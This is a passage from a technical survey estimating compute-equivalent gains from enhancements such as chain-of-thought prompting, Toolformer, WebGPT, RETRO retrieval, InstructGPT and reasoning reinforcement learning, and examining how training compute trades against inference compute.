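| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 1.4 |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 1.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.2 |
| Aqua (algebra) | 0.05 |

Aqua, the only mathematical test of the eight, has the lowest multiple in the table, 0.05, even though chain of thought helped most there. The low figure is an artefact of a baseline that falls with size, as the previous section explained. The two models are 0.53 orders of magnitude apart, and 0.05 is 1.3 orders of magnitude below 1, so the prompt must have raised the smaller model's score by about two and a half times as many points as the baseline fell between the two sizes.

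Davidson and colleagues give two reasons why the estimates differ so much. Most of the questions in the second set depend on knowledge or understanding language, where writing out steps helps less than in arithmetic. The largest PaLM model was also badly undertrained, which made extra compute look less useful than it is. Davidson and colleagues expected the Anthropic models to be closer to compute-optimal because they were newer, although Lanham and colleagues did not publish pretraining details.

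A rough calculation suggests that undertraining is not the whole explanation. If a well-proportioned model could have matched the largest PaLM with two to four times less compute, the multiple of 9 on GSM8K would shrink to between about 2 and 4.5. That is still above nearly all of the second set of results, and the multiple on the letter-joining task would still be more than 16. The kind of task therefore probably matters a great deal, but it is unclear how much, because none of the tests with high multiples for PaLM appear in the second set.

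Lanham and colleagues mainly investigated whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. They found that this varied widely by task, and that the reasoning of more capable models was often more of an after-the-fact justification. If a model has in effect settled on an answer before writing its reasoning, the reasoning can't raise its score much, which would fit the low multiples. They also found evidence against the idea that chain of thought helps simply because the model does more computation before it answers.

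### Toolformer

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, taught GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. They first showed the model a few passages containing tool calls and had it insert its own calls into ordinary web text. For example, in a sentence saying that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29 percent, passed a test, a useful call just before the percentage uses the calculator to compute 400/1400.

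A program then ran the calls, and the researchers kept only those whose results lowered the model's loss on the words that followed. The loss had to be lower than both the loss with no call and the loss with the call but not its result. They fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the remaining calls. When the fine-tuned model writes a call, a program pauses the model, runs the tool and inserts the result into the text.

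The table shows scores in percent on five of their tests. The column "tools off" is the fine-tuned model when it can't make calls.

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer | GPT-3 (175B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (facts) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| ASDiv (word problems) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Dateset (dates) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |
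| MLQA (German questions on an English text) | 16.5 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 1.1 |

GPT-3 took about 20 times as much training compute as GPT-J, so Davidson and colleagues put the multiple above 20 for facts, mathematics and dates. For dates, the factor of 20 only reflects which models the researchers had available. The questions include what day of the week it was 30 days ago, which a model can't work out without knowing today's date. GPT-3 did worse on them than GPT-J, so a larger training run would probably not have helped. On the mathematics test ASDiv, Toolformer slightly outscored GPT-3 even with its tools off, so by the same rule the fine-tuning alone would have a multiple of over 20. Schick and colleagues suspected that the many examples of calculator calls had improved the model's own arithmetic.

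Toolformer scored lower than GPT-3 on all three question-answering tests. Schick and colleagues attributed this to their simple search engine, which often returned irrelevant passages, and to the model's inability to rephrase a query or look through several results. For these tests, Davidson and colleagues instead compared Toolformer with OPT, a 66-billion-parameter model with seven times GPT-J's training compute, and got a multiple above 7. But OPT scored only slightly higher than plain GPT-J on TriviaQA (45.7 against 43.9) and lower on Natural Questions (11.4 against 12.8). OPT and GPT-J belong to different model families, and here seven times the compute brought almost no improvement.

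In the translation test, the text was in English and the question was in one of six languages. Toolformer scored higher in every language with its translator than with its tools off, but the fine-tuning itself had lowered its score in several languages. Overall, it did worse than plain GPT-J in German, Chinese and Arabic. Davidson and colleagues therefore counted no gain, a multiple of 1. Applying the two-model rule mechanically would have given a multiple of more than 20 in five of the six languages, because GPT-3 mostly failed to answer in English as instructed and scored close to zero.

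The fine-tuning took about 0.1 percent of GPT-J's pretraining compute. That excludes the compute used to produce the training examples, which was considerable for some tools. The researchers had to process over a million documents to get a few thousand useful calculator calls. It also excludes the compute used to run the tools, one of which, the question-answering system, is itself a language model. When the researchers repeated the experiment with smaller models and three of the tools, most of the benefit appeared only in models with at least about 775 million parameters, although Wikipedia search also helped smaller ones.

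### WebGPT

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) connected GPT-3 to a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received the question, the text of the current page and a summary of its actions so far, and replied with a command, such as to run a search, follow a link or quote a passage. It then wrote its answer using the passages it had quoted. Because a pretrained model would not produce valid commands, the researchers recorded people answering questions with the browser and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 of these demonstrations.

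Davidson and colleagues estimated a training-compute multiple of about 13 because using eight times as many demonstrations improved the answers more than moving from 13 to 175 billion parameters. All the models compared had the browser, so the figure measures the value of more demonstrations, not web access.

The trends published by Nakano and colleagues can be used to check this. They scored answers with a reward model, trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Doubling the demonstrations raised the score by about 0.13 points, and doubling the model's parameters raised it by about 0.09, though the second trend was noisier. At those rates, eight times the demonstrations (three doublings) would add about 0.39 points, and going from 13 to 175 billion parameters (3.75 doublings) would add about 0.34. Gaining 0.39 points from parameters alone would take 4.3 doublings, or about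 20 times as many parameters. About 60 percent of the time, people would prefer the answer of a model that scores 0.39 points higher.

The much larger multiple, over 220, comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. This comparison is with plain GPT-3, and the WebGPT models also wrote several answers and submitted the one that the reward model rated highest. The smallest WebGPT, with 760 million parameters and four attempts per question, gave truthful and informative answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

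GPT-3's rate of true and informative answers did not rise with its size, so the multiple has no upper limit on this test, and 220 is just the ratio between the largest and smallest models. Nakano and colleagues argue that this is to be expected, because pretraining rewards a model for repeating misconceptions that are common in its training text, and would do so even with unlimited data and compute. The scoring also differed, since people graded WebGPT's answers and an automatic measure graded GPT-3's. The best WebGPT model still gave true and informative answers only 54 percent of the time.

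### Retrieval

A model can also look up text that resembles what it is reading, without deciding to search. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes one such system, RETRO. It divides the text into chunks of 64 tokens and, for each chunk, finds similar passages in a database, along with the text that came after them. A small added network processes these passages, and the main model draws on them when predicting the next chunk.

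The researchers mostly trained RETRO models from scratch, but they also added retrieval to finished models by freezing the original parameters and training only the new parts. This training used 3 percent as many text sequences as pretraining. Davidson and colleagues calculated their multiples from these converted models. On C4, a collection of web pages, a converted model with 172 million parameters predicted text better than an ordinary one with about 1.5 billion, and one with 425 million beat an ordinary one with about 7.5 billion, which gives multiples of 8 and 17. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, even the smallest converted model beat the largest ordinary one, which gives a multiple of 43. The parameter counts behind these multiples all include the retrieval parts. Under the definition of the CEG, both counts in each comparison should leave them out, which raises the three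 multiples to about 10, 19 and 53.

Results barely changed on two other tests. In one of them, Curation Corpus, a model predicts the summary of an article it has just read. Borgeaud and colleagues expected little gain there because the summaries contain only information from the article and were not in the database.

The high figure for WikiText-103 has the opposite problem, because the database contained some of the test text. In a separate experiment on the same articles, a model without retrieval had a perplexity of 23.0. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Retrieving from a copy of Wikipedia without the test articles reduced it to 19.0, and retrieving from the full database of 1.8 trillion tokens reduced it to 3.9. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute part of the last drop to copies of the test articles that their filters missed. Copying can't explain all of RETRO's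 benefit, because RETRO also did better than ordinary models of every size on Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited after the researchers collected the database.

Borgeaud and colleagues also measured the gain from retrieval across a range of model sizes, which is rare for these techniques. For models of 150 million to 7 billion parameters trained with retrieval from the start, the gain stayed roughly equivalent to having ten times the parameters. Within that range, a single multiple describes retrieval on web text fairly well.

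### Fine-tuning on human preferences

InstructGPT, which Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2022, introduced the kind of post-training that turned GPT-3 into a usable assistant. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 examples of people carrying out instructions. They then trained a reward model on people's rankings of answers, and used reinforcement learning to make GPT-3 produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

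Davidson and colleagues compared how often human judges preferred each model's answers. They found that fine-tuning on the examples improved a prompted GPT-3 more than making it 30 times larger, and that reinforcement learning then added the equivalent of more than a further 130-fold increase in size. Multiplying these gives their figure of over 3,900. A footnote to the same passage instead gives 4 × 130 = 520. The 30 and the 4 probably come from different pairs of model sizes. GPT-3 came in sizes of roughly 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, so the largest is about 29 times the size of the middle one, which is about 4.6 times the size of the smallest. Davidson and colleagues use 3,900 everywhere else in the survey, but don't explain the discrepancy.

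The multiplication is questionable with either number. A 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did better than a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on examples, which supports the factor of 130. Getting 3,900 also requires assuming that the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model would match a prompted GPT-3 with 30 times as many parameters, or over 5 trillion, and nobody had trained one to check. Even the lower figure of 520 requires a comparison with a hypothetical GPT-3 of about 680 billion parameters.

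Davidson and colleagues also caution that the preference result is overly optimistic, because reinforcement learning had trained the model to produce outputs people prefer. On most standard language tests, InstructGPT did little or no better than GPT-3. It did best on TruthfulQA and on two summarization tests, where the smallest InstructGPT outscored the largest GPT-3, which gives a compute multiple of over 130. GPT-3 did not improve with size on TruthfulQA.

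### Learning from a larger model, or from its own answers

Microsoft fine-tuned Orca on millions of detailed answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which improved the model about as much as 10 times the training compute would have. The fine-tuning took about 2.5 percent of the original training compute.

This gain requires a better model to act as the teacher. The cost excludes the teacher's training compute, and the strongest model has no teacher. Imitation can therefore narrow the gap between small and large models but can't improve the largest ones. Davidson and colleagues also note that a model trained this way may improve only on the kinds of tasks in its training data, although Orca's improvement seemed broad.

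A model can learn without a teacher if a program can check its work. In 2022, Patrick Haluptzok and colleagues had models write programming puzzles and solutions, ran the solutions, and fine-tuned the models on the ones that worked. A million such examples improved their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, more than switching to a model with 2.7 billion did, a gain equivalent to multiplying its training compute by more than 22. The improvement took about 0.04 percent of the pretraining compute.

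Checking the solutions improved results in a separate experiment, in which a small model learned from a larger one's solutions. The small model's score rose from 7.5 to 38.2 percent when it was trained only on working solutions, and to 21.5 percent when it was trained on all of them. The method is harder to apply to subjects without an automatic check. The baseline had no extra training in programming, so the multiple would be lower against a model that had already had extra training on ordinary code.

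### Scores with and without tools since 2025

Developers now often publish a model's score on the same test with and without tools such as web search or code execution. These pairs are cleaner than most of the evidence from 2020 to 2023 because both scores come from the same model. They provide the two scores that the calculation needs, but not the rate at which the score without tools rises with training compute.

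Outsiders also usually can't get a lower bound on the multiple by comparing two models, because developers of leading closed models rarely disclose training compute. A model's scores with and without tools therefore show how much tools help it on that test, but a multiple calculated from them would depend almost entirely on an assumption about how quickly scores rise with training compute.

The score without tools may not be the right baseline either, because training a model to use tools can change how well it does without them. With its tools off, Toolformer scored nearly twice as high on word problems after fine-tuning for tool use, but more than a quarter lower on German questions. A recent model's published score without tools could similarly be higher or lower than the score the same base model would get without training in tool use, and developers would have to test both versions to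 find out.

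## Reasoning training

Reasoning training uses the same kind of reinforcement learning as InstructGPT, but a program judges the answers instead of people. OpenAI released the first model trained this way, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published the first detailed account of the method with its R1 models. The training used little compute compared with pretraining and raised scores on many tests, so its CEG was high. The CEG calculation changes once developers use about as much compute for reasoning training as for pretraining.

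### How a model learns to reason

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give the details of a typical setup. They took a language model with 8 billion parameters and first fine-tuned it on examples of written-out reasoning. They then ran a loop:

1. The training program picks 48 problems from a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems with known answers.
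2. The model writes 16 separate attempts at each problem, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution. It chooses tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. A checking program ignores the reasoning, compares the final answer with the correct one, and gives a reward of +1 or −1.
4. The training program subtracts the average reward for that problem from the reward of each attempt.
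5. It adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable.
6. The loop starts again with the updated model.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are right. The average reward is −0.5, so each right attempt counts as +1.5 and each wrong one as −0.5. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Khatri and colleagues left such problems out of the update, and permanently dropped any problem the model solved at least 90 percent of the time. The method only works on problems the model can already solve sometimes, so it needs a well-pretrained model to start from.

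The checker scores only the answer, so bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck earns the full reward, as it did with the early verifiers. The chains of thought also tend to get longer during training, so the researchers cut off overlong attempts by inserting a sentence telling the model that time is up and it should give its answer.

Most of the compute goes into writing the attempts. In a typical run by Khatri and colleagues, 64 of the 80 GPUs wrote attempts and 16 updated the parameters. An attempt can be 14,000 tokens long and is marked right or wrong only once, whereas in pretraining the model gets a correction at every token.

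### Epoch AI's estimate

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the CEG of reasoning training with the S-curve method. It fitted the curve to OpenAI's GPT models and used GPT-4o as the base model, since OpenAI probably built o1 on it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, the CEG of o1 at its highest reasoning setting was about 9. Epoch AI thought that reasoning training had most likely added less than 20 percent to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4o.

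The researchers repeated the calculation on the hardest level of MATH and on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American school mathematics competition. They also tested other versions of o1 and its successor, o3. Across models and tests, the CEG was usually between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of around 10.

Epoch AI suggested that this gain was plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these tests. That is doubtful, because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a factor of about 77 for the transformer. The estimates are hard to compare, though, since Gundlach and colleagues' is based on loss and Epoch AI's are based on test scores.

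For the second model family, Anthropic's Claude, Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer directly or think at length first. It again found multiples of 1 to 100, centred near 10. Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet works both ways, Epoch AI could split the gain. It attributed the gain from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking to reasoning training, and the rest to longer thinking. The two contributed about equally in orders of magnitude, so if the total is 10, each accounts for a factor of about 3.

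Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens per answer as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplied that by a further 10 to 20, bringing the total to 20 to 60 times as many as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the gain that Epoch AI attributed to training therefore also came with longer answers.

Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), plotted the same data as score against the number of tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lay only slightly below the line through the different settings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord concluded that training gave a small boost at a fixed length and that most of the gain came from chains of thought about 30 times as long, though he agrees that training enables the model to make good use of such long chains. Because the gains from training and from longer chains depend on each other, any split between them is partly a matter of convention,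 and the CEG for reasoning training is meaningful only for a given token budget.

### Where reasoning helps

Epoch AI also compared pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models on every benchmark in its collection that had scores for both. On about 10 percent of these benchmarks, the reasoning models were no better on average, which corresponds to a CEG of 1. On most of the others, they scored more than 5 percentage points higher. If the baseline gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a 5-point gain corresponds to a CEG of about 3.

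Non-reasoning models had been improving slowly on Mock AIME, and reasoning models scored far above them. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, and on a benchmark of creative fiction, reasoning models scored barely above the existing trend. OpenAI reportedly didn't see much improvement from o1-preview in personal writing and editing either. The CEG also varied among the tests where scores did improve. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a CEG four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

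The likely explanation is that a program can check a mathematics answer, so developers can train on mathematics directly, whereas nobody has a reliable automatic check for good fiction. Epoch AI thinks this is probably right in direction but isn't sure, partly because reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of open-ended answers, even though GPT-4.5 has a reputation for good writing and OpenAI probably trained it with more compute.

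Benchmarks tend to consist of tasks with short, checkable answers because those are easy to score. Much real work has no such answers, so the 10 percent is probably too low for it.

Training on one subject does not reliably help in others. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics improved performance on mathematical tasks of varying difficulty but had almost no effect on other tasks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, the same mathematics training in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse.

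### How far to trust the figure

Epoch AI's own list has training compute estimates for both base models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they are inferred from benchmark scores. If the researchers used those estimates, their calculation is close to the circular one described earlier.

The pairs of models are partly guesses. Besides the doubt about o3's base model, Epoch AI had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only reasoning training added. Its main evidence was that Anthropic described the newer model, without extended thinking, as an upgraded version of the older one. If Anthropic made other improvements between the two, the comparison would overstate the gain from reasoning training. The comparison of DeepSeek's models would instead understate the gain, because DeepSeek trained V3, the base model of R1, partly on the output of an earlier version of R1.

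Each curve is based on few models, and some of them may have seen the test questions in training. As explained earlier, the curve through the GPT models is probably too steep, which makes the CEG too low. The other errors could make it too high or too low. Epoch AI called the estimates highly uncertain but still considered them fairly strong evidence of a very large gain on some tests.

A multiple of 9 is less affected than a multiple of 100 by the problem that nobody could carry out the matching pretraining run. Ord puts the pretraining compute of OpenAI's reasoning models of the time at about 10^25 FLOP. Nine times that is well below the estimate for Grok 4, while a hundred times is twice the estimate. Developers could therefore carry out the run that a multiple of 9 refers to, and OpenAI did build a much larger pretrained model, GPT-4.5, in this period.

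### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, although OpenAI probably used less compute for its final training run. Epoch AI attributes this to better returns from post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Tripling post-training compute therefore added little to the total, and Epoch AI estimates that, with the new reasoning methods, doing so helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute.

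Epoch AI illustrated this with a round-number example. A developer might spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could match that performance with $20 million of pretraining, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold cut in pretraining restates the CEG of 10 as compute saved, which assumes the multiple is the same at both scales. The example also isn't independent evidence, because Epoch AI took the tenfold saving from rough estimates based on limited data.

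OpenAI could in principle have applied the same reasoning training to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it didn't because reinforcement learning needs many trial runs, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and many good training problems, which take time to write. OpenAI was also under pressure to release a model quickly, since Anthropic's models had been ahead at coding.

Reasoning training could not keep using so little compute for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were increasing this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute equals it after eight months, and another tenfold increase then requires several times as much compute overall. Epoch AI expected growth at that pace to end within about a year and OpenAI's next flagship to need more compute than GPT-4.5. The size of the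 GPU cluster that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra fits this forecast but doesn't confirm it.

### The return to ten times more reinforcement learning

Ord's estimate comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. They plot its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, against the compute used for reinforcement learning and against the compute used to answer. Using a hundred times more compute per answer raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, or 30 points per tenfold increase. Using a hundred times more reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent, or about 16 points per tenfold increase. A later chart for o3 shows the score rising from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute, again about 16 points per tenfold increase.

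Ord concluded that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as three times as much compute per answer. This fits a comparison of o1 and o3, since OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning and o3 needed about a third of the tokens for the same score. GPT-5 had a similar lead over o3, but that supports the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, and Ord inferred that figure from the rule itself.

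Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), mainly objects that Ord read slopes from a handful of points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. The lack of numbers is a weak objection, because *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the paper version of Ord's essay, reproduces a copy of the o1 charts with relative compute marked, which confirms the factor of 100. The stronger objection is that the slope depends on the training recipe. Epoch AI pointed to experiments by Khatri and colleagues, in which the best recipe had more than twice the slope of a common older one. OpenAI had little reason to optimise its recipe while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the training cost.

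Khatri and colleagues themselves did not find a constant return. They used over 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) to compare recipes, and found that the share of problems solved, R, follows an S-curve in reinforcement-learning compute C:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

R₀ is the starting level, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B the steepness. For the researchers' best recipe, B was about 2 in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. At that value, ten times the compute takes the model from half of its eventual gain to 99 percent, and the next factor of ten adds less than 1 percent. The 8-billion-parameter model levelled off at solving about 64.5 percent of the validation problems. The researchers had predicted this level from the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and the second half followed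 the curve closely. A power law, the usual curve for pretraining, had wrongly predicted that the same model would eventually solve all the validation problems.

For a given base model, a ceiling limits the CEG of reasoning training, however much compute the developer spends. The ceiling depends on the setup. Computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised it from 52 to 61 percent under an older recipe, and allowing longer chains of thought also raised it. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

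Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how the gain from reinforcement-learning compute depends on pretraining. Testing this systematically with large language models would be too expensive, so they used chess. They pretrained small models on records of human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles with a known solution. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute added a number of points that was fixed for a given amount of pretraining data and grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that amount. Models with a lower pretraining loss also scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and this relationship was almost perfectly regular when the amount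 of reinforcement learning was large.

Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and stopped at points between 10 and 200 billion tokens. These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers expect the straight line to hold only while a model is far from its performance ceiling. But if the pattern holds at large scale, a better-pretrained model will gain more from ten times more reinforcement learning.

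A straight line and an S-curve are also hard to tell apart from a short run. Cheng and colleagues fitted both to Qwen3-14B and found them nearly indistinguishable over the fitted range. They then continued training to almost twice the compute. The model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and much less so for coding and planning. Doubling is 0.3 orders of magnitude, so this result weakly supports predictions about a factor of ten and does not support Ord's extrapolation to a factor of a million.

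Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports a steady, log-linear improvement with more reinforcement learning, including on problems that the model hadn't trained on. Meta measured the amount of reinforcement learning in training steps, so outsiders can't calculate the return on compute. It also penalised the model for thinking too long, and more training didn't always lengthen the model's reasoning. On some tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then began to lengthen its reasoning again.

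### Recomputing the multiple

The original definition of the CEG, C′/C, ignores the compute used for the enhancement, R, because it was negligible. DeepSeek spent 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, which was 3.75 percent of the pretraining compute, so including it would hardly change the result. When R is large, the developer could have used it for more pretraining instead, and the fair comparison is

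$$\text{net CEG} = \frac{C'}{C + R}.$$

At the top of Epoch AI's range, o1 took 20 percent more compute than GPT-4o, which would lower the CEG of 9 on GPQA Diamond to 7.5. If reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pretraining, the CEG halves.

Whether further reinforcement learning is worthwhile then depends on how fast C′ rises with R. Ord combined his rate with two earlier estimates of how compute per answer trades against training compute, and estimated that a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning gives the same gain as a 100-fold increase in pretraining. At that rate, ten times the reinforcement learning is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 100^(1/6), or about 2.2. The table applies this to a model with a CEG of 10 when reinforcement learning takes 1 percent of its pretraining compute.

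| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | CEG, original definition | Net CEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 22 | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 46 | 23 |
| 10 | 11 | 100 | 9 |

The gain keeps growing under the original definition, but the net CEG peaks when reinforcement learning takes about half as much compute as pretraining, and by the last row it is lower than at the start. The first and last tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute each give the same benefit as 2.2 times as much pretraining compute, but the first adds 9 percent to total compute, while the last multiplies it by 5.5. Ord believed that xAI had reached the third row with Grok 4 in July 2025, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far off.

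The result is very sensitive to the slope. If a better recipe doubled it, ten times the reinforcement learning would be worth 4.6 times the pretraining, and the net CEG would peak when reinforcement learning took twice as much compute as pretraining. If tripling reinforcement learning were always as good as tripling pretraining, as Epoch AI judged it to be when reinforcement learning used little compute, the net CEG would never fall. A ceiling on the gains from reinforcement learning, like the one Khatri and colleagues measured, would make the net CEG fall sooner.

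R is also harder to count than pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues measured it in GPU-hours and Shen and colleagues in FLOP. These units can give different shares because GPUs don't run equally efficiently in both phases. Epoch AI also raises, but does not settle, whether R should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote practice data for a smaller one.

Shen and colleagues measured the best division most directly, because they varied both kinds of compute. For their 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent of the total as the budget grew. They extrapolated their fitted law to the budgets at which larger models become the best choice, and got about 20 percent for a 50-million-parameter model and 28 percent for a 680-million-parameter one. The peak in the table is close to these shares, at a third of the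 total, but this may be a coincidence, because their results come from chess puzzles and the table from OpenAI's charts.

These shares apply when a model gets one attempt at each puzzle. Shen and colleagues also counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts was right. By that measure, reinforcement learning hardly improved the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse. More pretraining was often a better use of compute. Where the score doesn't rise, the net CEG is below 1.

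## Spending more compute on each answer

The net CEG includes the compute used for reasoning training, but not the compute a model uses to answer each question. This omission is large for reasoning models because their chains of thought are so long. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats training and inference as parts of one budget, which a developer can use to train a stronger model or to do more work on each question. Researchers first used a board game to measure how much of one kind of compute replaces the other.

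### Longer chains, more attempts and tree search

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let a model write more before it answers. A chain of thought ten times as long takes about ten times the compute. Later steps can build on earlier ones or correct them.

A model can also answer the same question many times, and something then has to pick one answer. A majority vote is cheap, but it works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. A checker, such as a program that runs tests or a trained verifier, can find a right answer that is rare. If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

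$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model has a 5 percent chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, 14 attempts give a 51 percent chance of at least one correct answer, and 100 attempts give a 99 percent chance. If the chance per attempt is one in 10,000, 100 attempts give only a 1 percent chance, and if it is zero, more attempts don't help. Sampling more answers therefore helps most on questions that the model already sometimes gets right.

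Tree search applies the checker to unfinished solutions. The model proposes several next steps, the checker scores them, and the program continues from the most promising ones, so it wastes less compute on solutions that start badly. Game-playing programs used tree search long before language models did.

The method that uses the fewest FLOP isn't always the fastest. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 500 competition problems. One long chain of reasoning needed fewer tokens than a majority vote over several attempts to reach the same accuracy, but voting could be 1.6 times faster because the attempts can run in parallel.

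### Constant-performance curves

A constant-performance curve is the set of pairs of training compute and inference compute that give the same score on a test. Its slope is the exchange rate between the two, usually given as the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute needed to replace one order of magnitude of training compute.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, show how to derive such a curve from the Chinchilla loss formula. With T = 6ND for training and I = 2N for each token of inference, N = I/2 and D = T/(3I). Putting these into the formula gives

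$$L = E + A\left(\frac{I}{2}\right)^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{T}{3I}\right)^{-\beta}.$$

For a fixed loss L, each value of I determines the T needed. A smaller model takes less compute to run but must be trained on more text to reach the same loss. Using Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted constants, Villalobos and Atkinson found that a developer could cut inference compute by 0.7 OOM by using 1.2 OOM more training compute. Below some size, no amount of text brings a model's loss down to L. The curve bends into an L shape there, as constant-performance curves generally do at their ends.

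An enhanced model and a larger unenhanced model can reach the same score with different amounts of training and inference compute. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measures only the difference in training compute. With the GPT-3 verifier, the larger model used 26 times as much training compute, while the smaller model with the verifier used seven or eight times as much inference compute.

### Hex

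*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the exchange rate between training compute and compute per move in Hex, a board game won by the first player to connect their own two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Before each move, a tree search explores likely continuations and runs the network on every position it adds, so the number of positions in the tree sets the compute per move.

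Jones trained all the models with search trees of 64 positions, then had them play on a 9 × 9 board with trees of 1 to 512 positions and measured their strength in Elo. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A model trained with 10 times the compute needed about one-fifteenth of the compute per move to play equally well, so 1 OOM of training replaced about 1.2 OOM of inference. This held until the tree had shrunk to a single position, the smallest possible.

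Jones had expected compute during play to be worth much less than compute during training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position it might meet.

Hex is convenient to study because it has simple rules and unlimited practice games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Connect Four and Pentago players also gain Elo in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, which suggests that at least the training-compute half of the relation isn't specific to Hex.

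Villalobos and Atkinson extended Jones's experiment and found that the exchange rate between training and inference compute changes with the level of play. For weak players, using 1 OOM less training compute required about 1.6 OOM more inference compute. For strong players, using 1.6 OOM more training compute saved only 1.1 OOM of inference compute, because larger networks alone stopped improving before they reached perfect play, and only a larger search tree closed the gap. At perfect play, training and inference could no longer be traded for each other, and there was a single best combination of network and tree.

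### Estimates for other techniques

Villalobos and Atkinson did the same analysis for several techniques, and the table gives the widest exchange they found for each. In their diagrams, they counted an exchange as efficient only while the rate was better than 6 to 1.

| Technique | Training compute (OOM) | Inference compute (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 1.2 | 0.7 |
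| Tree search in Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 |
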